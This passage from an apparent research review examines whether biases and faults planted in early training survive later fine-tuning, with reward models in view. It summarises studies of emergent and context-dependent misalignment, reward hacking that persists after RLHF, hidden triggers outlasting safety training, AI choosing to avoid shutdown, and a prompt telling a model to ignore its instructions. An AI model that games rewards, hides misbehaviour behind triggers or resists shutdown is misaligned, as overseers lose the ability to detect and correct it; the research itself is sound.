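The helpfulness and harmlessness objectives clearly interfere in HH-RLHF, the human comparison data that Bai and colleagues collected. Harmlessness lost 23.6 percent of its margin after helpfulness training, while helpfulness lost 68.8 percent after harmlessness training. Training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38 percent, although no pair had opposite labels in the two sets and under 1 percent of the prompts overlapped.

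Despite these unequal losses, the finished models were quite similar. The harmlessness margin ended at 0.71 in one order and 0.61 in the other, and the helpfulness margin at 0.28 and 0.23. Because the harmlessness margin was larger in both orders, the difference in forgetting seems to come mostly from the relative strength of the two signals rather than from training order.

Verbosity is the closest thing in these experiments to a known reward-model bias. Its margin was about four times as large as coherence's, fell only 6.7 percent during a later coherence stage, and ended at 3.78 in both orders. The coherence pairs were not designed to penalize long answers, so the setup resembles that of a developer who follows a length-biased stage with comparisons aimed at some other quality.

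The rising margins need careful interpretation. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction-following alone had already brought accuracy on honesty to 84 percent, so the second stage largely repeated what the model had already learned. The margin nearly doubled while accuracy rose by less than three points, which looks more like a general widening of score gaps than compounding. The average margin can also hide a loss of accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled even as accuracy fell by ten points, presumably because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

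Bhandari and colleagues also found that when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the largest losses were on the helpfulness pairs on which the model had been most confident. On UltraFeedback, the pairs on which the model had been most confident gained the most.

### What the near-orthogonal updates mean

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the second objective causes forgetting by directly opposing the first. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two losses' gradients during the second stage, where −1 means opposite and 0 means perpendicular. Because the averages were close to 0 (−0.007 to 0.028), they conclude that direct opposition probably isn't the main cause of forgetting, and suggest drift or unequal signal strength instead.

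This is weaker evidence than it looks. The LoRA update has about 84 million trainable parameters, and two unrelated directions in that space would typically have a cosine of around 0.0001, so a value of −0.007, though tiny, could still reflect a small, consistent conflict. The effect on the old objective also depends on the size of the gradients.

The other measurement compares the trained LoRA matrices after the first stage with the change made in the second. These were also perpendicular, but that was almost certain to happen because standard LoRA software fills one matrix of each pair with random numbers before training starts. For this model and rank, those random numbers alone have an expected length of about 48.9, and the matrices measured 48.8 to 49.4 after the first stage. The measurement therefore mostly compared the second stage's change with random starting values, so it can't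 show whether later training reversed earlier learning.

All eight runs used the same base model, LoRA and a single random seed. The large differences between datasets would probably replicate, but small ones, such as 0.28 versus 0.23, may not.

### When later pairs hardly differ in values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied which stage of training gives a policy its stance on contested subjects. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and then on preferences. At regular checkpoints, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer's stance as supportive, opposed or neutral.

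Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts match the stances in the data, although neither dataset's creators set out to teach a political stance. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals, which apparently reflect GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse.

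Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which is fair for most of their results, but on climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of support by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model.

Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test it, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then trained policies to prefer either the supporting or the opposing answers.

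With this contrast, DPO could shift the values substantially. In the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, the probability of supporting immigration rose by 53 points when the supporting answers were preferred, and the probability of opposing it rose by 46 when the opposing answers were preferred. On abortion, the corresponding shifts were 84 and 90 points. SimPO moved the same model less, by 15 points toward supporting immigration, and PPO hardly moved it.

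Bhatia and colleagues attribute these differences to the algorithms. PPO's penalty holds the policy near its starting point, and SimPO's training signal shrinks once the better answer leads by a set margin. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times the rate they used for the other two, which could account for much of the gap. PPO wasn't stable in every case. After Alpaca fine-tuning, it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and opposition to progressive economic policy by 54. The published tables list identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models in that condition, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

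*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) provides supporting evidence from much larger models. Engels, Conmy and colleagues applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, the resulting models closely resembled the production models, which had also gone through later training. They limit the claim to Gemini, and the comparison doesn't show whether the later stages lacked contrast or had it and failed to change the behaviour.

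The point about contrast applies directly to scalar reward models, because a feature that both answers share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry gradient. The finding that supervised fine-tuning sets the policy's values is harder to apply to reward models, because a new scoring layer doesn't automatically give a high score to the stance the policy takes most often.

### Trying to remove a preference

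In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether later training can undo an early preference. They selected survey questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. For party, they paraphrased 100 questions into 2,500 training examples and kept another 100 questions for testing. They made eleven versions of the training set that differed only in the share of examples favouring the Democratic answer, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

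They measured each model's leaning with an agreement score:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_{\text{Dem}}}{n_{\text{Dem}}+n_{\text{Rep}}}$$

The two counts are the numbers of questions on which the model chose the Democratic and the Republican majority answer, so 0.5 means balance. The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every training path began with supervised fine-tuning. One path stopped there, one added DPO, one added GRPO, and two added both in opposite orders. GRPO, the reinforcement learning variant from the first section, favours answers that score above their group's average.

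In the first set of experiments, only the final stage had an uneven mixture. On questions covered by the training set, the models usually ended up more one-sided than their data. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the Llama model's party score was on average 14 points more extreme than the mixture. The gap was 17 points when GRPO came before DPO, but only 0.2 points when DPO came before GRPO. Across three models and three ways of grouping people, the path ending in DPO amplified the imbalance more than the path ending in GRPO in eight of nine cases. On questions outside the training set, the models leaned the same way as the data, but usually less strongly.

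The scoring rule exaggerates this amplification because it counts only the most probable answer. A model that gives every Democratic answer a probability of 60 percent scores 1.0. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the amplification shrank, especially for supervised fine-tuning, but it did not disappear.

The next experiment tested whether further training could bring eleven Llama models, whose scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, back to 0.5. A second round of supervised fine-tuning always did so, using a mixture with 40 to 60 percent Democratic answers. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models' scores close to where they started. DPO needed about 70 percent Democratic answers to bring the purely Republican model to 0.5. GRPO could not bring that model to 0.5 even when the reward favoured only Democratic answers.

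The table shows how many of the eleven starting models never reached balance on the party questions, whatever the final mixture.

| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then supervised again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
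| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues used the starting mixture in every stage before the last, so on the longer paths the last stage had to undo two rounds of biased training. The higher counts may reflect the extra biased stage as much as the combination of methods.

### Why balanced data behave differently under DPO

The loss functions explain most of this pattern. Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels on a question favour answer $a$ over answer $b$. The preference for $a$ that minimizes each loss is:

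| Training method | Preference for $a$ at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (log-odds) | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Bradley-Terry reward model (score gap) | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| DPO (log-odds) | starting log-odds $+\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |

With evenly split labels, the logarithm is zero. Supervised fine-tuning and Bradley-Terry training then have their lowest loss where the model has no preference. DPO instead has its lowest loss at the preference the model started the stage with, because Liu and colleagues, like Bhandari and colleagues, reset the reference to the current model at the beginning of the stage. The old preference survived balanced DPO, but this doesn't show that it was hard to remove, because the loss did not favor removing it.

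With enough training, a scalar reward model should behave more like the supervised case here, because balanced pairs reduce an undeserved bonus, as in the earlier length example. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for DPO and GRPO, which surely helped it erase old preferences. A reward model with a very gentle final stage, such as the one Bai and colleagues used, could have the right target and still not reach it.

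The same formula explains DPO's amplification. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in this study, a 60 percent majority adds 4.05 to the log-odds, which turns even odds into about 58 to one if training reaches the minimum of the loss. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same labels would settle at odds of 1.5 to one.

GRPO fails for another reason. For each question, the researchers drew one target answer and compared all eight of the policy's attempts with it. If all eight attempts choose the same Republican answer, they all earn the same reward, none is above average, and the policy learns nothing from that question. Ordinary reward models learn from fixed pairs, so they can't get stuck this way. Generative judges trained by reinforcement learning might get stuck if every sampled verdict on a pair is the same.

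### Equal scores with different histories

Models can reach the same score, such as 0.5, through different training. Liu and colleagues tried to shift each of 297 Llama checkpoints toward the group it did not favour. Some of these checkpoints had similar final scores but different first stages. They recorded the flip rate, which is the share of answers that changed from the favoured group's majority answer to the other group's.

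The experiments used five interventions. One prompt attributed the opposing answer to most people or to researchers, and another told the model to ignore its instructions and give that answer. A third intervention altered the model's activations as it ran. The last two changed the weights: one halved the update from the last training stage, and the other fine-tuned the model on 40 examples that favoured the opposing side.

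The table gives flip rates for three of these. Retraining on 40 examples has two columns, one for models with two stages of training and one for models with three. The other columns cover two-stage models.

| Lean after first → final stage | Override prompt | Last update halved | 40 examples, two stages | 40 examples, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% | 41% |
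| Democratic → Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican → Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% | 83% |
| Neutral → Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% | 44% |
| Republican → Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Democratic → Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% | 62% |

Halving the last update is the least informative test. If the last stage moved a model from a strong Republican lean to a Democratic one, undoing half of that change should move the model back toward the Republican lean.

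The 40-example test is closer to the check for masking that compares how fast a bias returns with how fast a control acquires it. It can compare models that once leaned Republican with controls that started neutral, after both ended up Democratic. After three stages, 83 percent of the reversed models' answers flipped back, against 41 percent for the controls. The opposite direction gave a similar result, 62 against 44 percent. After two stages, the difference was small in one direction and absent in the other. Qwen and OLMo models whose lean had changed also flipped more often than those that began neutral, by 55 to 34 percent for Qwen and 64 to 37 percent for OLMo. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models relearn old training data unusually fast after researchers reverse its visible effects.

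Prompts had the opposite effect. The override prompt flipped 58 percent of answers in two-stage models that were neutral throughout, but only 7 percent in those that moved from Republican to neutral and 5 percent in those that moved from Democratic to neutral. This may be because balanced supervised fine-tuning leaves a model unsure on each question, with confidence under 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unsure model is easy to sway. Each group contains only two to four models, but the longer training paths show the same pattern.

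The reversed models would therefore have appeared the most stable in an audit that varied only the prompts, even though a few dozen training examples could restore much of the old preference. Liu and colleagues did not run these tests on reward models, and the prompt results have no direct equivalent there because a scalar reward model doesn't follow instructions.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated tasks

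Liu and colleagues also tested whether a preference could pass to another model through data that never mention it. They took pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models to imitate these answers, a process called distillation, and gave the smaller models the opinion survey.

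The students' agreement scores differed in the same direction as their teachers', but by less than a tenth as much. The teachers' scores differed by 63 points on average, and their students' by 3.6 points for a small Llama model, 1.5 for Qwen and 5.6 for OLMo. The direction was the same for every training path, dataset, grouping of people and student model when the results were averaged over the other factors.

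It is less clear that a value was transferred. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too, so the models had partly learned to favour certain option numbers. On the common-sense test, which also uses numbered options, two opposed teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose "1". A student could have copied this habit and so appeared to share its teacher's politics. This explanation is incomplete, because transfer also occurred through lettered options and free-form mathematics, but the survey itself still used numbers. The same caveat applies to the removal experiments.

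Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that removing examples of an undesirable trait, such as confusion about dates or expressions of negative emotion, from supervised fine-tuning data often fails to remove the trait from the model. If traits can pass through seemingly clean data, checking preference labels for visible bias may not be enough either.

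### Contrast, method and starting strength

These studies got different results on how much preference training can change because they measured different things. Training on UltraFeedback hardly moved most stances in *Value Drifts*, while Bhandari and colleagues got some of their largest margins with pairs from the same dataset. UltraFeedback's pairs differ strongly in how well the answers follow instructions but only weakly in their stance on immigration, so the same stage can overwrite one preference and leave the other almost unchanged. By contrast, the two answers in each survey pair that Liu and colleagues built differ only in opinion.

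Removing a bias depends on the direction of the labels as well as on contrast. Balanced labels should remove a bias under the Bradley-Terry loss but preserve it under DPO with a fresh reference. Under DPO, removing the bias takes a majority of labels favouring the other side, and that majority must be larger when the starting preference is stronger. For a reward model, a stronger starting preference mainly lengthens the training needed.

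The role of contrast fits the earlier prediction that, in reward models, human comparisons should weaken an inherited length bias sooner than a leaning such as Gemma's toward communion. Bhatia and colleagues trained reward models for their PPO experiments but reported stances only for the policies. One could test whether contrast has the same effect on reward models themselves by training separate ones on the standard and the high-contrast pairs, then comparing how they score matched supporting and opposing answers.

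## Experiments that plant a fault early and then train on clean data

A bias is easiest to trace when researchers plant it themselves, because they know which examples carried it and can train a control model without them. They have done this with image classifiers, text classifiers and policies. None of the experiments described here used a scalar reward model, so how far their results apply to reward models depends on how similar the set-up is. The experiments on image classifiers came first and give the clearest evidence of when a fault survives.

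### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on this data learned to link the square with dogs. They then adapted it, along with a control classifier pretrained on the unaltered pictures, to other image collections that contained no yellow squares. They measured the fault by counting how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture led to a wrong classification.

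Retraining only the last layer left the fault in place on every new task tested. Retraining all the layers weakened the fault but did not remove it. That weaker result may also depend on the architecture. The main experiments used a small network called ResNet-18, and the other architectures tested resisted the fault better after full retraining.

Adding squares to more pictures made the original classifier more sensitive to the squares, but the number of altered pictures had no clear relation to the sensitivity that remained after fine-tuning. Altering a small fraction of the pictures was enough for some sensitivity to remain.

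Salman and colleagues explain the fault's survival with a linear argument, similar to the null-space result from Evron and colleagues, that depends on the new pictures containing no squares. Adding squares to the new data, spread evenly so that they predicted nothing, removed the fault when all the layers could change. It did not fully work when only the last layer was trainable, presumably because the frozen layers had already mixed the square with features that the new task needed.

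Less artificial faults also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, the early training data had people in the dog pictures but never in the cat pictures. After fine-tuning on 485 dog and 485 cat pictures without people, the classifier still reacted strongly to people, whichever layers were retrained. Ordinary ImageNet models also carried over biases that nobody had planted. Laying a chain-link pattern over test pictures from another dataset skewed the predictions of models fine-tuned on that dataset, but not those of models trained on it from scratch.

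The result with faces is harder to explain. Salman and colleagues first trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. They then trained it on 10,000 new faces with equal numbers in all four groups, so gender no longer predicted age. Even when they retrained every layer, the network remained more sensitive to gender than a control first trained on balanced data.

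The later data contained the contrast needed to correct the bias, so the linear theory predicts that the bias would gradually fade. Perhaps training stopped too soon, or the network fitted its training faces so well that little error remained to drive a correction. It may also matter that both stages had the same task, because the network began the second stage with features that mixed age and gender but would still have predicted age fairly well. None of these explanations has been tested.

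### What rebalancing can do

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pretrained one network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and three control networks to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then retrained every layer of each network on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 new attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the network detected the attribute in photographs that lacked it.

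For seven of the 11 attributes, the network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the worst control. For the other four, including earrings and eye bags, it was more biased, but the gap closed as fine-tuning data increased, at about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. The bias was more likely to carry over when an attribute was harder to see than gender and when it correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data.

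Wang and Russakovsky also changed the make-up of the fine-tuning data, either by collecting different photographs or by giving the existing ones different weights. They kept the test data the same. The table shows the result for eye bags with MoCo, a published pretrained network. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

| Women's share of the training photographs with eye bags | Gap with different photographs | Gap with reweighting |
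|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in the test data) | −0.46 | −0.45 |
| 30% | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| 40% | −0.05 | −0.17 |

The loss in accuracy was small. With different photographs, the chance that the network scored a face with eye bags above one without them fell from 88 to 85 percent.

A second kind of bias, poor performance on things underrepresented in the pretraining data, was also easy to correct. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4 percent of household objects in photographs from around the world, compared with 13.1 percent for one pretrained on a more geographically varied collection. Both were fine-tuned on 128 images, a tenth of them from the worldwide set. Doubling the worldwide share, which takes about 13 more of those images, raised the ImageNet network to 21.7 percent, a larger gain than the more varied pretraining gave.

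The table does not show that the inherited bias has gone, though. In the recursion from the theory section, the final bias is the sum of what remains from the early stage and what the new labels add. At 20 percent, the fine-tuning data introduced a new association between eye bags and men. Moving to 40 percent removed most of that association, and could also have offset part of an inherited one. A total near zero can therefore include an inherited bias that something else cancels. The convergence with the control networks is better evidence that the inherited bias disappeared.

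### Why the two results are compatible

Wang and Russakovsky think their results probably differ from those of Salman and colleagues because they retrained whole networks, while Salman and colleagues often froze all but the last layer. That explains some of the disagreement, but the yellow-square bias and the preference for people both survived full retraining on data without them, and the link between gender and age survived full retraining on balanced data.

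A larger difference was in the later data. The clean photographs had no yellow squares, so nothing in them contradicted the fault. The celebrity photographs always showed men and women, with and without the attribute, so every batch included counterexamples to the inherited link. When Salman and colleagues provided similar counterexamples by scattering squares over the new pictures, full retraining worked for them too.

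This leaves the face experiment as the main remaining conflict. It most resembles moving a reward model from web votes to human comparisons, because both stages train the same judgement, whereas the network pretrained on gender had to learn a new task. The quick convergence at a few thousand photographs may therefore be too optimistic a guide for reward models.

### A language model with a new output layer

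In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining pass into any classifier built on the model. They attached a new classification layer to RoBERTa, a small language model, and fine-tuned it. Of the models in these experiments, this one is the closest in structure to a reward model.

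One classifier predicted a person's occupation from an online biography, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The other flagged toxic comments and was trained on almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues added random noise to the language model's word representations, applied an algorithm meant to remove bias from them, or replaced the whole model with an untrained one.

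These changes had much less effect on the finished classifiers than on the language model. After the bias-removal algorithm, the occupation classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Even the untrained model had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations after fine-tuning as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxicity the correlation was 0.64. Much of the bias evidently came from the fine-tuning data alone. A regression supported this, since 10 percent more biographies with "she" in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in the classifier's relative success on women, while a sizeable change in the language model's bias was associated with a change of only about half a percent.

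A further experiment by Steed and colleagues makes that result less reassuring. They removed every comment that mentioned certain groups from the toxicity data, so that fine-tuning taught nothing about words such as "gay" or "Jewish". The original pattern of false alarms disappeared in classifiers built on the untrained model (a correlation of 0.09) but hardly changed in those built on the pretrained model (0.93). When the fine-tuning data didn't mention these groups, the bias came from pretraining.

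Simple rebalancing also did little to change the pretrained model's bias. Equalising the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within occupations left a bias pattern that had a correlation of 0.94 with the old one. The researchers explain that changing the counts does not change how people write the biographies. Rebalancing worked well for the photographs, but this result suggests caution about correcting a text model by adjusting a single count.

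The experiment with missing comments may matter more for reward models than the main result. A toxicity classifier judges each comment alone, so it learns something from every mention of a group. In a reward model's pairs, a mention in the prompt or in both answers mostly cancels out, so the model can learn almost nothing about a group even when the preference data mention it often.

An early correction, like an early fault, can survive later fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned a language model with an objective that reduced bias, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it normally on another task. The first step could still reduce bias in the final classifier. Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their own findings, since both studies show fine-tuning changing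 what a model learned in pretraining.

### Swapping the instruction data

Christian and colleagues changed the base model and kept the preference data fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both the base model and the fine-tuning data, using policies instead of reward models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They then tested the twelve models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is the framing effect, where a treatment with a "90% survival rate" sounds better than one with a "10% mortality rate".

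Each bias received a score from −1 to 1, based on how much a biasing element in the prompt changed the model's answers. A model's 32 scores formed its profile. The study tested whether models had more similar profiles when they shared a pretrained model or when they shared an instruction dataset.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
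|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The silhouette score measures how well each model fits its own group, with 1 as the best possible value. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. They used LoRA, but this probably doesn't explain the grouping, because they found the same grouping in models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

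The pretrained model clearly mattered more than the instruction data. But 0.104 is a low score, and models with the same pretrained base were only about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest. Most of the variation between profiles came from neither factor alone.

It is also unclear whether the biases planted in pretraining could have been measured before fine-tuning. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects logical judgement, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and the pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the models fine-tuned on swapped data shifted in the same direction as their base model had. The surviving influence may be a tendency to respond to fine-tuning in a certain way, which Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias. If reward models behave like this, measuring the base model before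 preference training could miss an inherited influence that shows up only afterwards. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers those differences as well as the training text.

### How quickly emergent misalignment reverses

Researchers can also plant a much broader fault with narrow data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, and even claim that humans should be enslaved. They first reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

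Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then found, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that this misalignment can be surprisingly easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the share to 0.5 percent. That makes about 140 examples, although the researchers give the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

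They attribute both the fault and its reversal to personas, the kinds of character that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Some internal features respond to morally questionable or sarcastic characters, and training on bad code or bad advice strengthens those features. If the flawed data mainly changed which character the model plays, a few good examples could change it back. Later work on the early stage of training is consistent with this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict a model's misalignment from its activations before the narrow fine-tuning.

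On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their normal level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Almost any good data quickly reduced the broad misbehaviour, but correcting the insecure coding required data that addressed it.

OpenAI's Wang and colleagues also found an early sign of masking. When they mixed good and bad examples, the feature for a toxic persona became more active with only 5 percent bad data, though their behavioural test still found no misalignment at that level.

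### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested directly for masking in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then seemed fine on the standard questions, but misaligned answers were ten times as common, at 0.41 percent, when the prompt asked for a format resembling the earlier code.

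Those rates are very low. The 0.41 percent is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), compared with about one on the standard test. Most came from only two of the questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and the pattern reappeared with another set of clean data and with a DeepSeek model, so it is probably real. But the clean stage had removed nearly all of the fault, even when the model was tested under the conditions most likely to reveal it.

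Mixing the clean and flawed examples into one training set worked much worse than training on the clean examples afterward. With 20 percent insecure code, the GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard test and 22.3 percent of the time with the code-like format. The model could fit both kinds of data by behaving badly only when the prompt looked like code. A later stage with only clean examples doesn't reward this behavior, though it may not remove it if the clean examples never resemble the earlier flawed ones. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so the difference between their results only roughly indicates the effect of order.

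According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a more realistic setting at Anthropic. Their model had learned reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. After ordinary RLHF, it still misbehaved in some contexts but not in others. This result is more relevant to real pipelines than the insecure-code result because the fault arose from reinforcement learning and the attempted fix was a standard one.

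Results from Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that some planted triggers can outlast later safety training. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean, contrasting data to flawed data can even strengthen a hidden fault.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

Most of these faults entered through fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead intervened at the earliest stage, training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training data. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the text, in which AI systems facing a difficult choice behaved either well or badly.

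The models answered 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
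|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The gap between the two was 36 points before this stage and 25 after it, so most of the early difference survived a realistic form of post-training.

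The safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power, so this result is not a general measure of how much pretraining survives. The later data only weakly challenged what the model had learned early, and theory predicts that early lessons last under that condition. Post-training data about deception and seeking power might have closed more of the gap.

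Before post-training, the bad documents had raised misalignment by six points on the matching questions, but afterwards the model trained on them was less misaligned than the control. The simple recursion cannot produce this reversal, because it lets later training shrink a difference from the control but never reverse it. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clearer representation of it. The result could also be due to chance, since each condition had only one training run and the documents had no initial effect on the textbook questions.

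Timing also mattered. When the bad documents appeared only in a late part of base-model training, some of the resulting increase in misalignment did last through post-training. Adding the good documents late worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2 percent for models trained on them throughout and 15.2 percent for models trained on them only in an extra 1-billion-token stage at the end, which used about a tenth as much added text.

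In the test, a model only chooses between two written options, so the results measure stated inclination more than conduct. This matters less when applying the findings to reward models, which also compare written options. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could add a scoring layer to each, train them all on the same comparisons and see whether they still rank the aligned action differently. This would directly test whether a known difference in pretraining text affects a reward model's scores.

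### How well a planted fault stands in for a web-vote bias

Experiments with rare triggers, such as a yellow square, probably overstate how well a bias toward long answers learned from forum data would survive. The square has nothing to do with the right answer and never appears in the later data, whereas human comparisons constantly involve answers of different lengths, and the longer one sometimes really is better. These experiments are a better model for a penalty on an unusual dialect or on words for a small group.

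By contrast, the clean later data may make these experiments understate how well a bias survives. Human annotators and AI labellers may like long or confident answers as much as forum voters do, and a second stage trained on their preferences would then maintain the bias or add to it. These experiments mostly tested second stages that were neutral or actively good, so their results are close to a best case for removing a shared bias like length.

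The size of the early dataset is also a poor guide to whether its biases will last. In the experiments with yellow squares, the number of altered pictures was not clearly related to how much of the bias remained after fine-tuning. A tenth of the good documents about AI, when used last, had nearly as much effect as the full set. Web votes come in millions of pairs, but that alone doesn't show that their biases will persist. What the later stages test and how long they train seem to matter more.

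The face experiment is the closest match in form, because gender appeared in every picture and predicted age imperfectly, much as length predicts votes. The planted fault survived full retraining on balanced data. But the experiment used 10,000 faces and a small image network, whereas the reward-model case involves a large language model and several hundred thousand comparisons. A closer test would train one model on web votes altered so that the longer answer wins more often by a known amount, train another on the unaltered votes, and then fine-tune both on the same human comparisons.

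Some of the policy results probably carry over to reward models better than others, and the quick reversal of emergent misalignment may not carry over well. A policy writes as a character, and a little more training may change which character it adopts. A reward model judges what others have written. It inherits the same features, but the comparisons it is trained on determine whether its scoring layer uses them. These experiments don't show that 140 good pairs would correct a reward model that had learned to favour bad advice.

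Misbehaviour that depends on context is more likely to have an equivalent in reward models, because a reward model reads the prompt along with the answer and can apply a bias to some prompts and not others. One trained first on Stack Exchange and then on chatbot conversations might score chat answers fairly but still favour long answers when a question looks like a forum post. Tests that use only chat prompts would miss this. Researchers could check for it by scoring the same pairs of answers under prompts written in the style of each earlier dataset. They would not need thousands of samples to detect a small difference, because a reward model returns a number for every answer.

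## When an AI labels the preferences: does its bias add to the inherited one?

Training a reward model on AI-labelled preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss moves its inherited bias part of the way toward the labeller's, as in the recursion from the theory section. This stage therefore increases the model's bias only if the labeller's is stronger. DPO with a fresh reference instead adds the labeller's bias to the inherited one.

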